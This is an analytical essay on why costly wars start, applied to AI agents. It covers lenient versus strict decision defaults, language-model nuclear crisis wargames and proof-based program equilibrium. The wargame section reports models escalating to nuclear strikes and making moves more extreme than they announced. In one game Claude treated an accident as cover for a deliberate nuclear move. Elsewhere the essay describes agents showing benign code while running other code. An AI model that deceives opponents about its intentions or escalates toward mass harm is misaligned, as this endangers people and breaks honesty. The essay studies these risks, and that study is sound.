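Military organisations have contained errors partly because different people respond differently to the same message. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. All but one recognised the mistake and did nothing. Thirty copies of one AI model, given the same order and information, would probably all have ignored it or all have obeyed.

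## Whether costly conflicts begin by mistake, fear or calculation

A lenient default can keep one AI system from attacking another that meant no harm. It can't stop a system that attacks because it expects to gain, and it may encourage such an attack. Its value depends on what usually starts the conflicts that leave everybody worse off. A false alarm like the one Petrov dismissed could start a war only by mistake, but many real wars seem to have started because a government understood its opponent well enough and chose to fight.

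### The puzzle of costly war

Both sides lose something in a war, so both should prefer to agree beforehand on whatever the fighting would have settled. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that a theory of war has to explain why they fight instead.

Suppose the owners of the two fleets, A and B, both claim a coast worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and the fighting would cost each side 0.1. On average, A gets 0.5 from war (0.6 − 0.1) and B gets 0.3 (0.4 − 0.1). Both owners would do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the coast. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

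Fearon finds three explanations of war that solve this puzzle. A side may have information about its strength or resolve that it has reason to hide or distort. The sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Or they may be fighting over something they can't divide. Some familiar explanations don't solve the puzzle. A might expect to gain more than it loses from a war, but some split would still give it more. The lack of a world government means that nobody will punish A for attacking, but it doesn't explain why attacking would be better than a deal.

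He considers only leaders who reason correctly and suffer the losses of war themselves. He thinks it matters a great deal in practice that some leaders gain from wars while other people suffer the losses. A default in A's code wouldn't restrain an owner who orders an attack for that reason.

### Hidden strength and resolve

Two sides that disagree about who would win may have no deal that both would accept. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning and so wants at least 0.5 of the coast, while B thinks it has a 0.7 chance and so wants at least 0.6. Their demands add up to more than the whole coast.

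Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces, and it knew how far its own untested army had improved. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia thought it was strong enough to refuse. Japan couldn't correct this mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and Japan might have ruined its plan for winning by explaining it.

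The sides can also agree about who would win and still fight. Suppose A doesn't know whether a war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. A can seize part of the coast and leave B to decide whether to fight for it. If B's cost is 0.1, it will let A keep up to 0.7 of the coast, and if its cost is 0.3, it will let A keep up to 0.9. Seizing 0.7 therefore avoids war. If A seizes 0.9, it keeps all of that when B yields and gets 0.5 on average when B fights. Seizing 0.9 is better for A if it thinks B is more likely than not to yield, so A may knowingly accept almost an even chance of war.

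B can't solve this by telling A how much it would lose by fighting, because it would claim the smaller loss either way. Fearon proves that when B faces no penalty for lying, A's demand will be the same whatever B says, unless A chooses its demands at random. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and doing so can itself bring war closer.

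A lenient default doesn't remove either problem, and it can make the second one worse. Suppose A thinks B has a 40% chance of yielding, so it seizes only 0.7 and there is no war. Then B publishes a lenient default. A takes this as a sign that B hates fighting, raises its estimate to 60%, and seizes 0.9, accepting what it thinks is a 40% chance of war. If its first estimate was right, the announcement has raised the chance of war from zero to 60%. B can reduce this danger by making clear that its default governs attacking first, not how it responds once A has seized something.

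### Promises that nobody can enforce

Sometimes both sides know everything relevant and still can't make a deal last. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because misplaced trust can get a gunslinger killed the first time.

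Fleets are in this position when striking first is a large enough advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.6 if both attack at once, 0.75 if A attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A surprise attack is worth 0.65 to A and 0.45 to B, so A will keep the peace only if it has at least 0.65 of the coast, and B will do so only if A has no more than 0.55. At every possible split, at least one fleet gains by attacking first, although a 60–40 split would be better for both than the simultaneous war that may result.

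Fearon doubts that advantages this large have often caused wars, since European leaders before 1914 had lived at peace for years with the weapons they eventually used. He thinks a smaller advantage usually makes other causes more dangerous by narrowing the bargaining range. If the first striker's advantage were only 0.05, the range would shrink from 0.5–0.7 to 0.55–0.65.

If A alone adopts a lenient default, the first-strike problem gets worse, because B can count on striking first. If both adopt it and each can confirm that the other has, they could credibly promise not to strike first. But a fleet that gains from a surprise attack has a strong incentive to show the other side lenient code and run something else.

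A shift in power can cause a war even without a first-strike advantage. Suppose the coast yields an income of 1 a year, and each side values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so the whole coast is worth 10. War costs each side 1. A would win with probability 0.6 this year, but its fleet will be stronger from next year, which raises the probability to 0.8. From then on, A can demand 0.9 of the income, because B would get no more by fighting. A can offer B at most this year's whole income for waiting. Waiting is then worth 1.9 to B and attacking now is worth 3, so B attacks.

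In this example, B attacks without misreading anything or fearing that A will ever attack. As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later. A's leniency doesn't help B, because B's problem is what A will demand once it is stronger. A could solve this with code that permanently limited its share to slightly less than 0.7, if B could be sure that A would never rewrite it. Such code would be a commitment about bargaining, which a lenient rule for unclear predictions doesn't provide.

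Powell (2006) also traces wars to large, rapid shifts in power. Some of these shifts come from the bargain itself, when the territory at stake affects who would win the next war. His examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. AI agents might be especially prone to this problem if one could greatly improve its abilities within weeks, because its rival would have little time to reach a deal.

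Fearon finds the third cause, indivisible stakes, the least convincing. Governments can pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that a bargaining range exists even when the stakes are indivisible. If the coast had a single harbour that the fleets couldn't share, a draw that gave it to A with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is better for both than war. It is hard to get the loser to accept the result, though, and a lenient default helps with that only if the loser also has no wish to seize the harbour.

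### Fear, threats and concessions

This leaves the fear game, in which neither fleet wants to attack unless it expects to be attacked. The lenient default suits this game best, but Fearon thinks it farfetched that two governments would get stuck in it, because if each only wants reassurance, they should be able to talk. He notes that Schelling saw a danger in the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and that Powell replied in 1989 that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries.

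Talking may not solve the problem so easily. In the fear game, A is better off if B holds back, whatever A plans to do. A gets 0 instead of −100 if it also holds back, and −60 instead of −80 if it attacks. So A would promise peace even if it were about to attack, and B knows this. A still does better to keep the promise if B believes it, but the promise can't reassure a B that suspects A of having other motives. Fearon's own point about cheap talk therefore counts against his quick dismissal of fear. The objection is also weaker against Schelling's version with an unreliable warning system, because two fleets can promise peace sincerely and still raise false alarms.

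In a 1976 book, the American political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways a conflict like this can go wrong. In his spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. Threats make the spiral worse, and restraint can stop it. In the deterrence model, B wants the coast and is looking for signs of weakness. If A makes concessions or hesitates, B concludes that it can take more, so A should make clear that it will fight. Writers commonly illustrate the spiral with the First World War and the failure of deterrence with the concessions to Hitler at Munich.

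If A and B are in a spiral, A should adopt the lenient default and tell B, but if B is an aggressor, A should be careful about doing either. A can't tell which situation it is in by watching B, because B might move its drones forward out of either fear or greed. The inspection was meant to settle this, but it has revealed nothing in the case that concerns A.

A could try to satisfy both models by promising not to attack first while threatening to retaliate. But B may be unable to tell whether A's drones are meant for retaliation or a surprise attack, so a threat that would deter B if it were greedy may alarm B if it is afraid.

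### How often fear starts wars

According to Fearon, most historians and political scientists think that in many or most wars, leaders considered fighting a costly but worthwhile gamble. He also thinks preventive wars, which a declining side starts before it gets weaker, are more common than preemptive ones, which a side starts because it expects an attack. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

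In 1995, the political scientist Dan Reiter tried to count preemptive wars, which he defined as wars that broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Among wars between states since 1816, he found only three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours.

Even these three are open to dispute, because the count depends on what leaders were thinking. Historians still argue about whether Egypt intended to attack in 1967. Fearon writes that European leaders in 1914 didn't worry about losing the first strike until late in the crisis, and he mentions an important school of historians who think Germany wanted the war. If those historians are right, the largest of the three wars doesn't belong on the list.

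Leaders have made mistakes about each other, but often not the kind that a lenient default prevents. Fearon lists several wars commonly blamed on one side's misjudgment of the other's willingness to fight: Germany misjudged Russia or Britain in 1914, Hitler misjudged Britain and France, Japan misjudged the United States in 1941, and in 1950 North Korea misjudged the United States, which then misjudged China. In each case, one side wrongly expected the other to hold back, which is the opposite of a false alarm. A public show of leniency by the opponents would probably have made this mistake more likely.

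This is the strongest historical evidence against relying on a lenient default, but it has gaps. A count of wars leaves out the crises in which fear nearly started one. It is also weak evidence of how often an agent that could attack within minutes, without consulting anybody, would do so out of fear. The political disadvantages of attacking first may explain part of the rarity. Fearon notes that in 1914 they competed with the military advantages, and Meir turned down a pre-emptive strike in 1973 partly because of such disadvantages. An AI agent would weigh them only if its designers made it do so.

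### What inspection would leave behind

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligences in a series of posts that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2022. They call a conflict costly if there is another outcome that all the agents would have preferred. A war over the coast is costly in this sense whenever the bargaining range isn't empty.

In their analysis, agents can avoid some costly conflicts if they are good enough at disclosing private information and making commitments that others can believe. Off the disputed coast, A and B could show each other enough to agree on who would win and how much each minds fighting, then bind themselves to a split. This would have dealt with the disagreement between Russia and Japan, and it would let A promise not to exploit its growing strength. But the agents must acquire these abilities before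 they are able to fight, and in their view this probably won't always happen.

Two causes of conflict would remain even if the inspection worked perfectly. One is miscoordination. Suppose A's designers have committed it to fight unless it gets at least 0.7 of the coast, and B's designers have committed it to fight unless A gets no more than 0.5. Both demands fall within the bargaining range, and each agent can read the other's demand in full. They will fight anyway, because each set of designers gambled that the other would give way. A lenient fallback could help. If both programs refrained from attacking when their demands clashed, the coast would stay disputed without a fight, as long as neither side preferred to seize it.

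The other cause is a preference for conflict. An agent might be spiteful, for example, and value the other side's losses. Suppose that in the fear game B values every point A loses at 0.7 of a point. A surprise attack on a peaceful A now gives B −60 + 70 = 10, while peace gives it 0. B would also rather attack if A attacked. Spite has turned the fear game into a temptation game, and if A reads B's code correctly, it will learn that B is going to attack. A lenient default would help B only if the code were hard to read.

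The paper also describes how obedient agents could fight wars that their owners would reject, for example because the agents are locked into designs that can't solve information and commitment problems, or because they have unintentionally corrupted their owners' preferences.

The analysis describes possibilities without estimating how likely they are. It tentatively recommends research on how AI systems should bargain to avoid locking in catastrophic decisions, and on where preferences for conflict come from. It doesn't recommend research on a default for unclear predictions, which makes sense if the main dangers are expected to come from bargaining failures and bad preferences. Such a default would matter more if agents could fight before they could predict each other reliably.

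### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have started to look for these causes by having language models play out military crises. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues summarise two early studies, both from 2024, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations and found that most models escalated, suddenly and in no reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

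Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate tournament, in which three models led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models in a game assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intended action and then privately chose an actual one. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Whoever chose the more extreme option generally gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game. At nuclear levels, the computer had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one, and only that model would know it was an accident.

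The table shows wins against the other two models, and the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached two nuclear thresholds.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Went at least as far as a tactical nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

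Most of the escalation was deliberate. Claude usually did what it announced when little was at stake, but at the middle levels, where nuclear threats begin, 70% of its moves were more extreme than it had announced. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, by the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice further. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

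When a misreading decided a game, a player had typically underestimated its opponent's willingness to escalate. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to act with restraint and then escalate sharply near the end. Gemini twice mentioned GPT-5.2's habit of backing down and predicted something short of all-out war just before GPT-5.2's nuclear campaign. In another game, Claude was close to winning when it read GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign that its resolve was cracking, and it lost. Overall, though, Gemini tended to expect more aggression than it met. Payne suggests that this may explain why it responded so aggressively to threats. If so, Gemini was the closest of the three to an agent that acts on false alarms.

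The tournament gives some support to both of Jervis's models. Threats provoked more often than they deterred, since opponents backed down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves that Payne could follow up. But restraint also led to attacks. GPT-5.2 lost every game it played against the other models without a deadline, and Payne thinks they escalated because they counted on it not to respond. When it played a copy of itself without a deadline, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling that it might use nuclear weapons.

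GPT-5.2 kept holding back after its opponents had plainly escalated, when a lenient default no longer calls for restraint, so its losses aren't direct evidence against that default. They do suggest that an opponent that expects restraint will take advantage of it, and that a model may notice this without changing course. GPT-5.2 wrote in its notes that its opponents probably saw its restraint as weakness.

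Claude sometimes recognised a spiral of escalation, but it did not always de-escalate in response. In a game about fear of a first strike, it wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another game, against a copy of itself, it described a dangerous spiral but escalated anyway, arguing that backing down would teach every rival that pressure worked.

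The accidents, which happened in 86% of the games, came closest to Cold War false alarms because the other side couldn't tell them from deliberate moves. A hotline would help in that situation if the side responsible wanted to explain. Claude instead noted that its opponent didn't know about one of its accidents, and that this might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

Payne's rules explain some of this behaviour. Territory was the main measure of success, and one side's gain was the other's loss, so the game offered almost nothing like Fearon's bargaining range. A model that made a concession moved closer to defeat and earned nothing for avoiding a war. In the first-strike scenario, the model read that its opponent was preparing a massive attack, that it had credible evidence of this and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". A lenient agent that believed this might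 strike too, so the scenario can't show what a model would do with ambiguous evidence.

The models were also playing characters. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, which may partly explain why Gemini talked of using unpredictability as a tool. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently from one another under the same briefings, whichever side they played. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how they would behave without assigned roles. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that he can't completely separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario.

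The benchmark that Jensen and colleagues published in August 2026 has a much larger sample but no interaction. They put 9,514 prompts to eight models five times each, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of answers were a nuclear threat or strike, but every model chose a strike less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 was more restrained here than in Payne's tournament. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a game involves many decisions, but the difference suggests that an opponent, a deadline and a score can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

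Jensen and colleagues also tested something close to fear by adding sentences saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. In the version about a strategic strike, this made nuclear choices significantly more common for three of the eight models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points. The country the model was advising mattered more. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. The researchers point out that this gap may partly reflect real differences in national policy.

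The most useful finding for agents that inspect each other is that the models often answered the same prompt differently. All five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If B were such a model, it could hold back in A's simulation and then attack. Running several simulations would give A only a rough probability that B would attack. The researchers shuffled the order of the options and allowed some randomness in the models' answers, so B's designers could make it more consistent, but A would have to check that they had.

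The format also left out most of what a cautious agent might want to do, such as asking for more information, signaling privately or negotiating conditions. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. The models faced no opponent whose actions they could misread, and the researchers had no human experts' answers to compare with the models'.

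Models could not read their opponents' code in either study, and neither study compared a lenient default with a strict one. The reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its choice, so it is hard to tell fear from calculation even with Payne's 780,000 words of notes. A test closer to the disputed coast case would make peace worth more to both models than any attack, show one of them an ambiguous sign that the other was preparing to strike, and measure how often each default led to war.

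## What proofs show about defaults that the other side can read

The language models in those crisis games had to guess at each other's intentions. Suppose instead that the two fleets off the disputed coast run short, simple programs, and that each program reads exactly the code the other will run. The default can still decide whether there is a war, even though neither side has to act on an inspection that reveals nothing. If both fleets run CUPOD, the lenient program, and both have enough computing power, they attack each other.

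Each fleet correctly predicts an attack that neither wanted. This is probably the most awkward result for the lenient default, which is meant to prevent wars that nobody wants. But the result depends on a detail of how CUPOD works, and another program can avoid it while being just as lenient towards opponents it can't read.

### What each program guarantees

Critch and colleagues proved that, if the programs' proofs are sound, CUPOD never attacks a side that was going to hold back, and no opponent can exploit DUPOC, the strict program. Both results hold for every proof budget.

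Many readers have concluded that CUPOD would reach peace more easily. The table shows the outcomes in the fear game when both programs have the same budget.

| Fleets | Budget too small to prove anything | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| CUPOD and CUPOD | both hold back (0 each) | both strike (−80 each) |
| DUPOC and DUPOC | both strike (−80 each) | both hold back (0 each) |
| DUPOC and CUPOD | DUPOC strikes alone (−60 and −100) | DUPOC strikes alone (−60 and −100) |

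Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what two DUPOCs with a large budget would do. Roughly 95% wrongly expected both searches to run out without finding a proof. On this view, to prove that B will hold back, A would have to prove that B finds a proof that A will hold back, and so on without end, which no finite proof could contain. By the same reasoning, two CUPODs would find no proof and both hold back. The mistake is to assume that a proof has to follow every step of this regress, when a much shorter proof exists that works by referring to itself.

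### A prediction that makes itself true

The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, if Peano arithmetic can prove the statement "if φ is provable, then φ", it can prove φ.

The Riemann hypothesis is a famous unproved conjecture. Critch points out that if arithmetic could prove even the modest claim that the hypothesis is true if it has a proof, it could also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Arithmetic therefore can't, in general, prove that a statement is true if it has a proof.

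CUPOD is an exception because it acts on what it proves. Let p be the statement that CUPOD, facing a copy of itself, will strike. If p has a proof that fits within the budget, the search finds it, CUPOD strikes, and p is true. Anyone can confirm this by reading the code, so "if p is provable, then p" is itself provable, and Löb's theorem suggests that p must be provable too. The original theorem allows proofs of any length, but Critch proved a version for programs with limited budgets. In outline, it works like this:

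1. Write a sentence, ψ, that means "if this sentence has a short proof, the two CUPODs will strike". A sentence of arithmetic can refer to itself because every sentence has a code number, and arithmetic can describe numbers.
2. Suppose that ψ has a short proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is also a somewhat longer proof that ψ has a short proof.
3. Join the two proofs. If ψ holds, and ψ has a short proof, then the CUPODs will strike. The joined proof still fits within the budget.
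4. Each CUPOD finds the joined proof and strikes.
5. So if ψ has a short proof, the CUPODs strike. This is exactly what ψ means, so the argument up to this point has proved ψ.
6. That argument has a fixed length, which counts as short once the budget is large enough. So ψ does have a short proof, and the CUPODs strike.

Let Prov(n, X) mean that X has a proof of at most n characters. The budget is k, and g and h are smaller lengths, with g much smaller than h.

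```
(1)  Prov(k, p) → p                                     from CUPOD's code
(2)  ψ ↔ (Prov(g, ψ) → p)                               from the choice of ψ
(3)  Prov(g, ψ) → Prov(h, Prov(g, ψ))                   a longer proof checks a shorter one
(4)  Prov(g, ψ) and Prov(h, Prov(g, ψ)) → Prov(k, p)    from (2), joining the proofs
(5)  Prov(g, ψ) → p                                     from (3), (4) and (1)
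(6)  ψ                                                  from (2) and (5)
(7)  Prov(g, ψ)                                         because (6) has a short proof
(8)  p                                                  from (5) and (7)
```

Line 7 works because a single proof of ψ covers every large budget. Substituting a particular value of k adds only about as many characters as k has digits, so g can be far smaller than k. The whole derivation of p is short for the same reason, so CUPOD's search finds it.

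If "strike" becomes "hold back" throughout, the same eight lines prove that two DUPOCs both hold back. The proof doesn't use payoffs, so it applies to both the fear game and the temptation game. In the fear game, two CUPODs aren't in program equilibrium. If A's owner replaced CUPOD with a program that always holds back, B's CUPOD would find no proof of an attack and would hold back too, so both sides would get 0 instead of −80.

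### How much computing power it takes

Nobody has calculated how large the budget must be. Critch and colleagues assumed that the proof needed to check another proof is longer by only a constant factor. Duclaux and colleagues didn't assume this for their own proof system, and proved a weaker bound that grows with the sixteenth power of the length. A budget of a billion characters is a 30-digit number in binary, and 30 to the sixteenth power is about 4 × 10²³, far more than a billion. Their bound therefore can't show that a billion characters would be enough, although the true threshold may be much lower.

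With a very small budget, two CUPODs find no proof and hold back. A simple search would keep them there for a long time. Even at a trillion strings a second, with an alphabet of 100 symbols, it could try every seven-character string in ten minutes but not every eight-character one. Two fleets that searched this way would stay at peace because neither could work out what the other would do.

That peace isn't very secure. The theorem holds for any search order, and Critch and colleagues point out that two DUPOCs that tried the right proof first would cooperate within a fraction of a second. Two CUPODs that tried the corresponding proof first would attack just as quickly. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so if the fleets accept suggestions about which proofs to try, an outsider who wanted a war could start one by sending them a valid proof.

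### A repair that makes things worse

CUPOD's rule seems crude because it ignores how B would respond to A's restraint. Critch and colleagues also wrote a more careful program, DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection"), which strikes only if holding back would get A attacked. In the fear game, it seems like the right program for a reluctant fleet.

Critch and colleagues stated that DIMCID would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, and labelled the question easy. Duclaux and colleagues proved instead that, with a large enough proof-search budget, DIMCID defects against every opponent, including that program.

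The trouble comes from the meaning of "if" in formal logic, where "if A holds back, B strikes" is true whenever A doesn't hold back, whatever B does. A proof that DIMCID will strike would therefore also prove, in one more step, the statement whose proof makes DIMCID strike. This is another self-fulfilling prediction, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists regardless of B's code.

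A human commander who followed the same rule would ask what B would do if A held back, and would treat that as a real possibility even while leaning towards an attack. The logical "if" doesn't capture this, so designers who want an agent to reason about the consequences of its restraint can't simply write the condition as a formula and let the agent look for a proof.

### A lenient fleet meets a strict one

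In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They argued from symmetry, since CUPOD is DUPOC with the two actions swapped. But each program's proof checker doesn't swap them, so a proof about one action might not turn into an equally short proof about the other.

Duclaux and colleagues settled the conjecture for a proof system they designed for the purpose. It adds two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof always gives another valid proof of the same length. So if two programs play each other, swapping the actions everywhere in both makes each do the opposite of what it did before.

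Swapping cooperation and defection turns DUPOC into CUPOD and vice versa. The match is then the same except that the players have traded seats, yet each seat's action has flipped, so the two programs must act differently. DUPOC never cooperates with a side that defects, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates at every budget.

In the fear game, the strict fleet gets −60 and the lenient one −100, although the lenient fleet was going to hold back and the strict one would have preferred peace. Each could read all of the other's code, but neither could prove within its budget what the other would do. The strict fleet therefore acted on a false alarm, and the lenient one missed a real threat. If B's designers know that A runs DUPOC, they do much better by choosing DUPOC as well.

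The swap also means that each match in which strict programs cooperate has a counterpart in which lenient ones attack each other. For example, DUPOC and a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's cooperate with each other. In the table Duclaux and colleagues computed for twelve programs, CUPOD and the swapped version of that program attack each other. Lenient programs can therefore end up in conflict even when they run different code.

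Duclaux and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. Agents built on Anthropic's language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code in about two months. Lean rejects invalid steps, so it doesn't matter much who wrote the code. A reader has to trust Lean, the library of logic the proofs build on and ten definitions. The mistake over DIMCID is a good reason to want this kind of checking.

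### CUPOD against eight programs

The equilibrium analysis by Duclaux and colleagues uses eight programs. Two always take the same action, four simulate their opponent, and DUPOC and CUPOD search for proofs. The table shows how each fares against CUPOD and against DUPOC with large budgets.

| Opponent | Its rule | Against CUPOD | Against DUPOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always cooperates | both cooperate | both cooperate |
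| DefectBot | always defects | both defect | both defect |
| TitForTatBot | does what its opponent would do to CooperateBot | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| DBot | does the opposite of what its opponent would do to DefectBot | both cooperate | DUPOC alone defects* |
| OBot | cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | both defect | both defect |
| EBot | defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot, and cooperates with most others | both cooperate | DUPOC alone defects* |
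| DUPOC | defects unless it proves cooperation | DUPOC alone defects | both cooperate |
| CUPOD | cooperates unless it proves defection | both defect | DUPOC alone defects |

The two results with an asterisk depend on an unsolved problem in logic, and might be mutual cooperation instead.

If all eight opponents are equally likely, CUPOD averages about 0.9 in the temptation game and DUPOC about 1.9. In the fear game, they tie at −42.5. CUPOD's opponents lose less there, so the two sides together lose 80 per match with CUPOD and 100 with DUPOC. But if the matches marked with an asterisk end in cooperation, DUPOC's average rises to −27.5 and the joint loss with DUPOC falls to 60. These averages depend on an arbitrary choice of opponents, but they show that neither default is clearly better when fear is the only problem.

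In every fully cooperative equilibrium of the temptation game, each player chooses DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9. CUPOD appears in no equilibrium, cooperative or not.

The figure of 1/9 comes from a mixture of 6/9 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 DUPOC, in which everybody earns 2. DefectBot would earn 3 from each CooperateBot and nothing from the rest, for an average of 2, so it gains nothing by invading. OBot would earn 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DUPOC, also averaging 2. If TitForTatBot replaced any of the DUPOC, OBot would come out ahead. Most of this population is more trusting than CUPOD, and the small, strict DUPOC minority protects it.

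That protection is unnecessary in the fear game. Attacking a CooperateBot gives −60 and peace gives 0, so nobody has a reason to invade a population of unconditional cooperators. DUPOC's special role therefore depends on the single set of payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues used, as well as on its logic.

### Why an empty search is hard to verify

DUPOC cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and another program can reason about its finding that proof. To verify that CUPOD will cooperate, an opponent has to prove that CUPOD's search for a proof of defection will fail.

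The opponent could list every string up to CUPOD's budget and show that none of them is a proof of its own defection. That argument would be vastly longer than the budget. There might be a shortcut in a particular case, but Duclaux and colleagues show that no shortcut always works. Their example is a program that does the opposite of what it proves about itself:

```
ANTI(k), facing itself:
    if a search finds a proof, at most k characters long, that ANTI(k) will defect: cooperate
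    otherwise: defect
```

If ANTI, searching with budget k, found a proof that ANTI defects, it would cooperate, and the proof would have proved something false. So the search fails and ANTI defects. No proof of at most k characters shows that ANTI defects, because the search would have found it. So when a search with budget k fails, there isn't always a proof of at most k characters that shows what the program does as a result.

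CupodTrollBot defects if it can prove that its opponent's code is CUPOD's, character for character, and otherwise cooperates. DUPOC's code is different, so CupodTrollBot finds no such proof and cooperates. DUPOC will cooperate in return only if it can prove that CupodTrollBot's proof search will fail.

It is easy to prove that DUPOC and CUPOD are different programs, but much harder to prove that no short proof shows they are the same. If arithmetic were inconsistent, anything could be proved in it, including that the two programs are the same. DUPOC therefore has to establish, within its own proof budget of k characters, that the proof system contains no contradiction of up to about k characters.

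For any fixed length, there is a proof that no shorter contradiction exists, since there are only finitely many strings to check. Logicians know that this proof can't be extremely short, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result showing whether it can be about as long as the contradictions it rules out. If it can't, DUPOC attacks CupodTrollBot, which was going to cooperate. If DUPOC does find its proof, the two cooperate. Nine of the 78 pairings among their twelve programs depend on questions like this, and the paper reports them on the assumption that the proofs are too long for the programs to find.

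An opponent with a vastly larger budget than the lenient program could avoid the problem by checking every string, but rivals of similar ability can't count on that advantage. Off the disputed coast, a strict A might attack a CUPOD fleet that was never going to fire, even after A's engineers had read and understood all of the other side's code.

### When each side sees only part of the other

Leniency does better in the experiments with partial information. Duclaux and colleagues gave each of the eight programs probabilities for which program it was facing, with more weight on programs that resemble the real opponent. They measured resemblance either by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently or by counting the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's.

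As in the version of DUPOC for partial information, each program cooperates if the probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with is at least its caution level. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium in the temptation game. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes.

| Caution level | Transparency needed, information about behaviour | Transparency needed, information about code |
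|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, but at a caution level of 0.5, less than half of one answer's worth of information was enough.

The thresholds were sharp. With information about behaviour and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations almost always ended in mutual defection, although in a few narrow ranges they kept cycling and cooperated about 20% of the time.

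This supports modest leniency. If inspections reveal only a little, agents that accept reasonable odds can still cooperate, while agents that demand certainty cannot. But all the programs in a given run had the same caution level, so the experiment doesn't show how a lenient agent does against a stricter one. The thresholds also start at 0.5, which is much stricter than giving a complete stranger the benefit of the doubt. If the unsolved problem about proof lengths has the opposite answer, cooperation no longer appears at a single threshold, although it still prevails at high transparency.

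A's list also has only eight of the unlimited number of programs B could be, and it might not contain anything like the real B.

### Changes that the other side can't see

Reading the other side's program achieves nothing if each side can change what its own program does without the other noticing, which Duclaux and colleagues call an undetectable deviation. Leaving aside randomised outcomes, the only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game.

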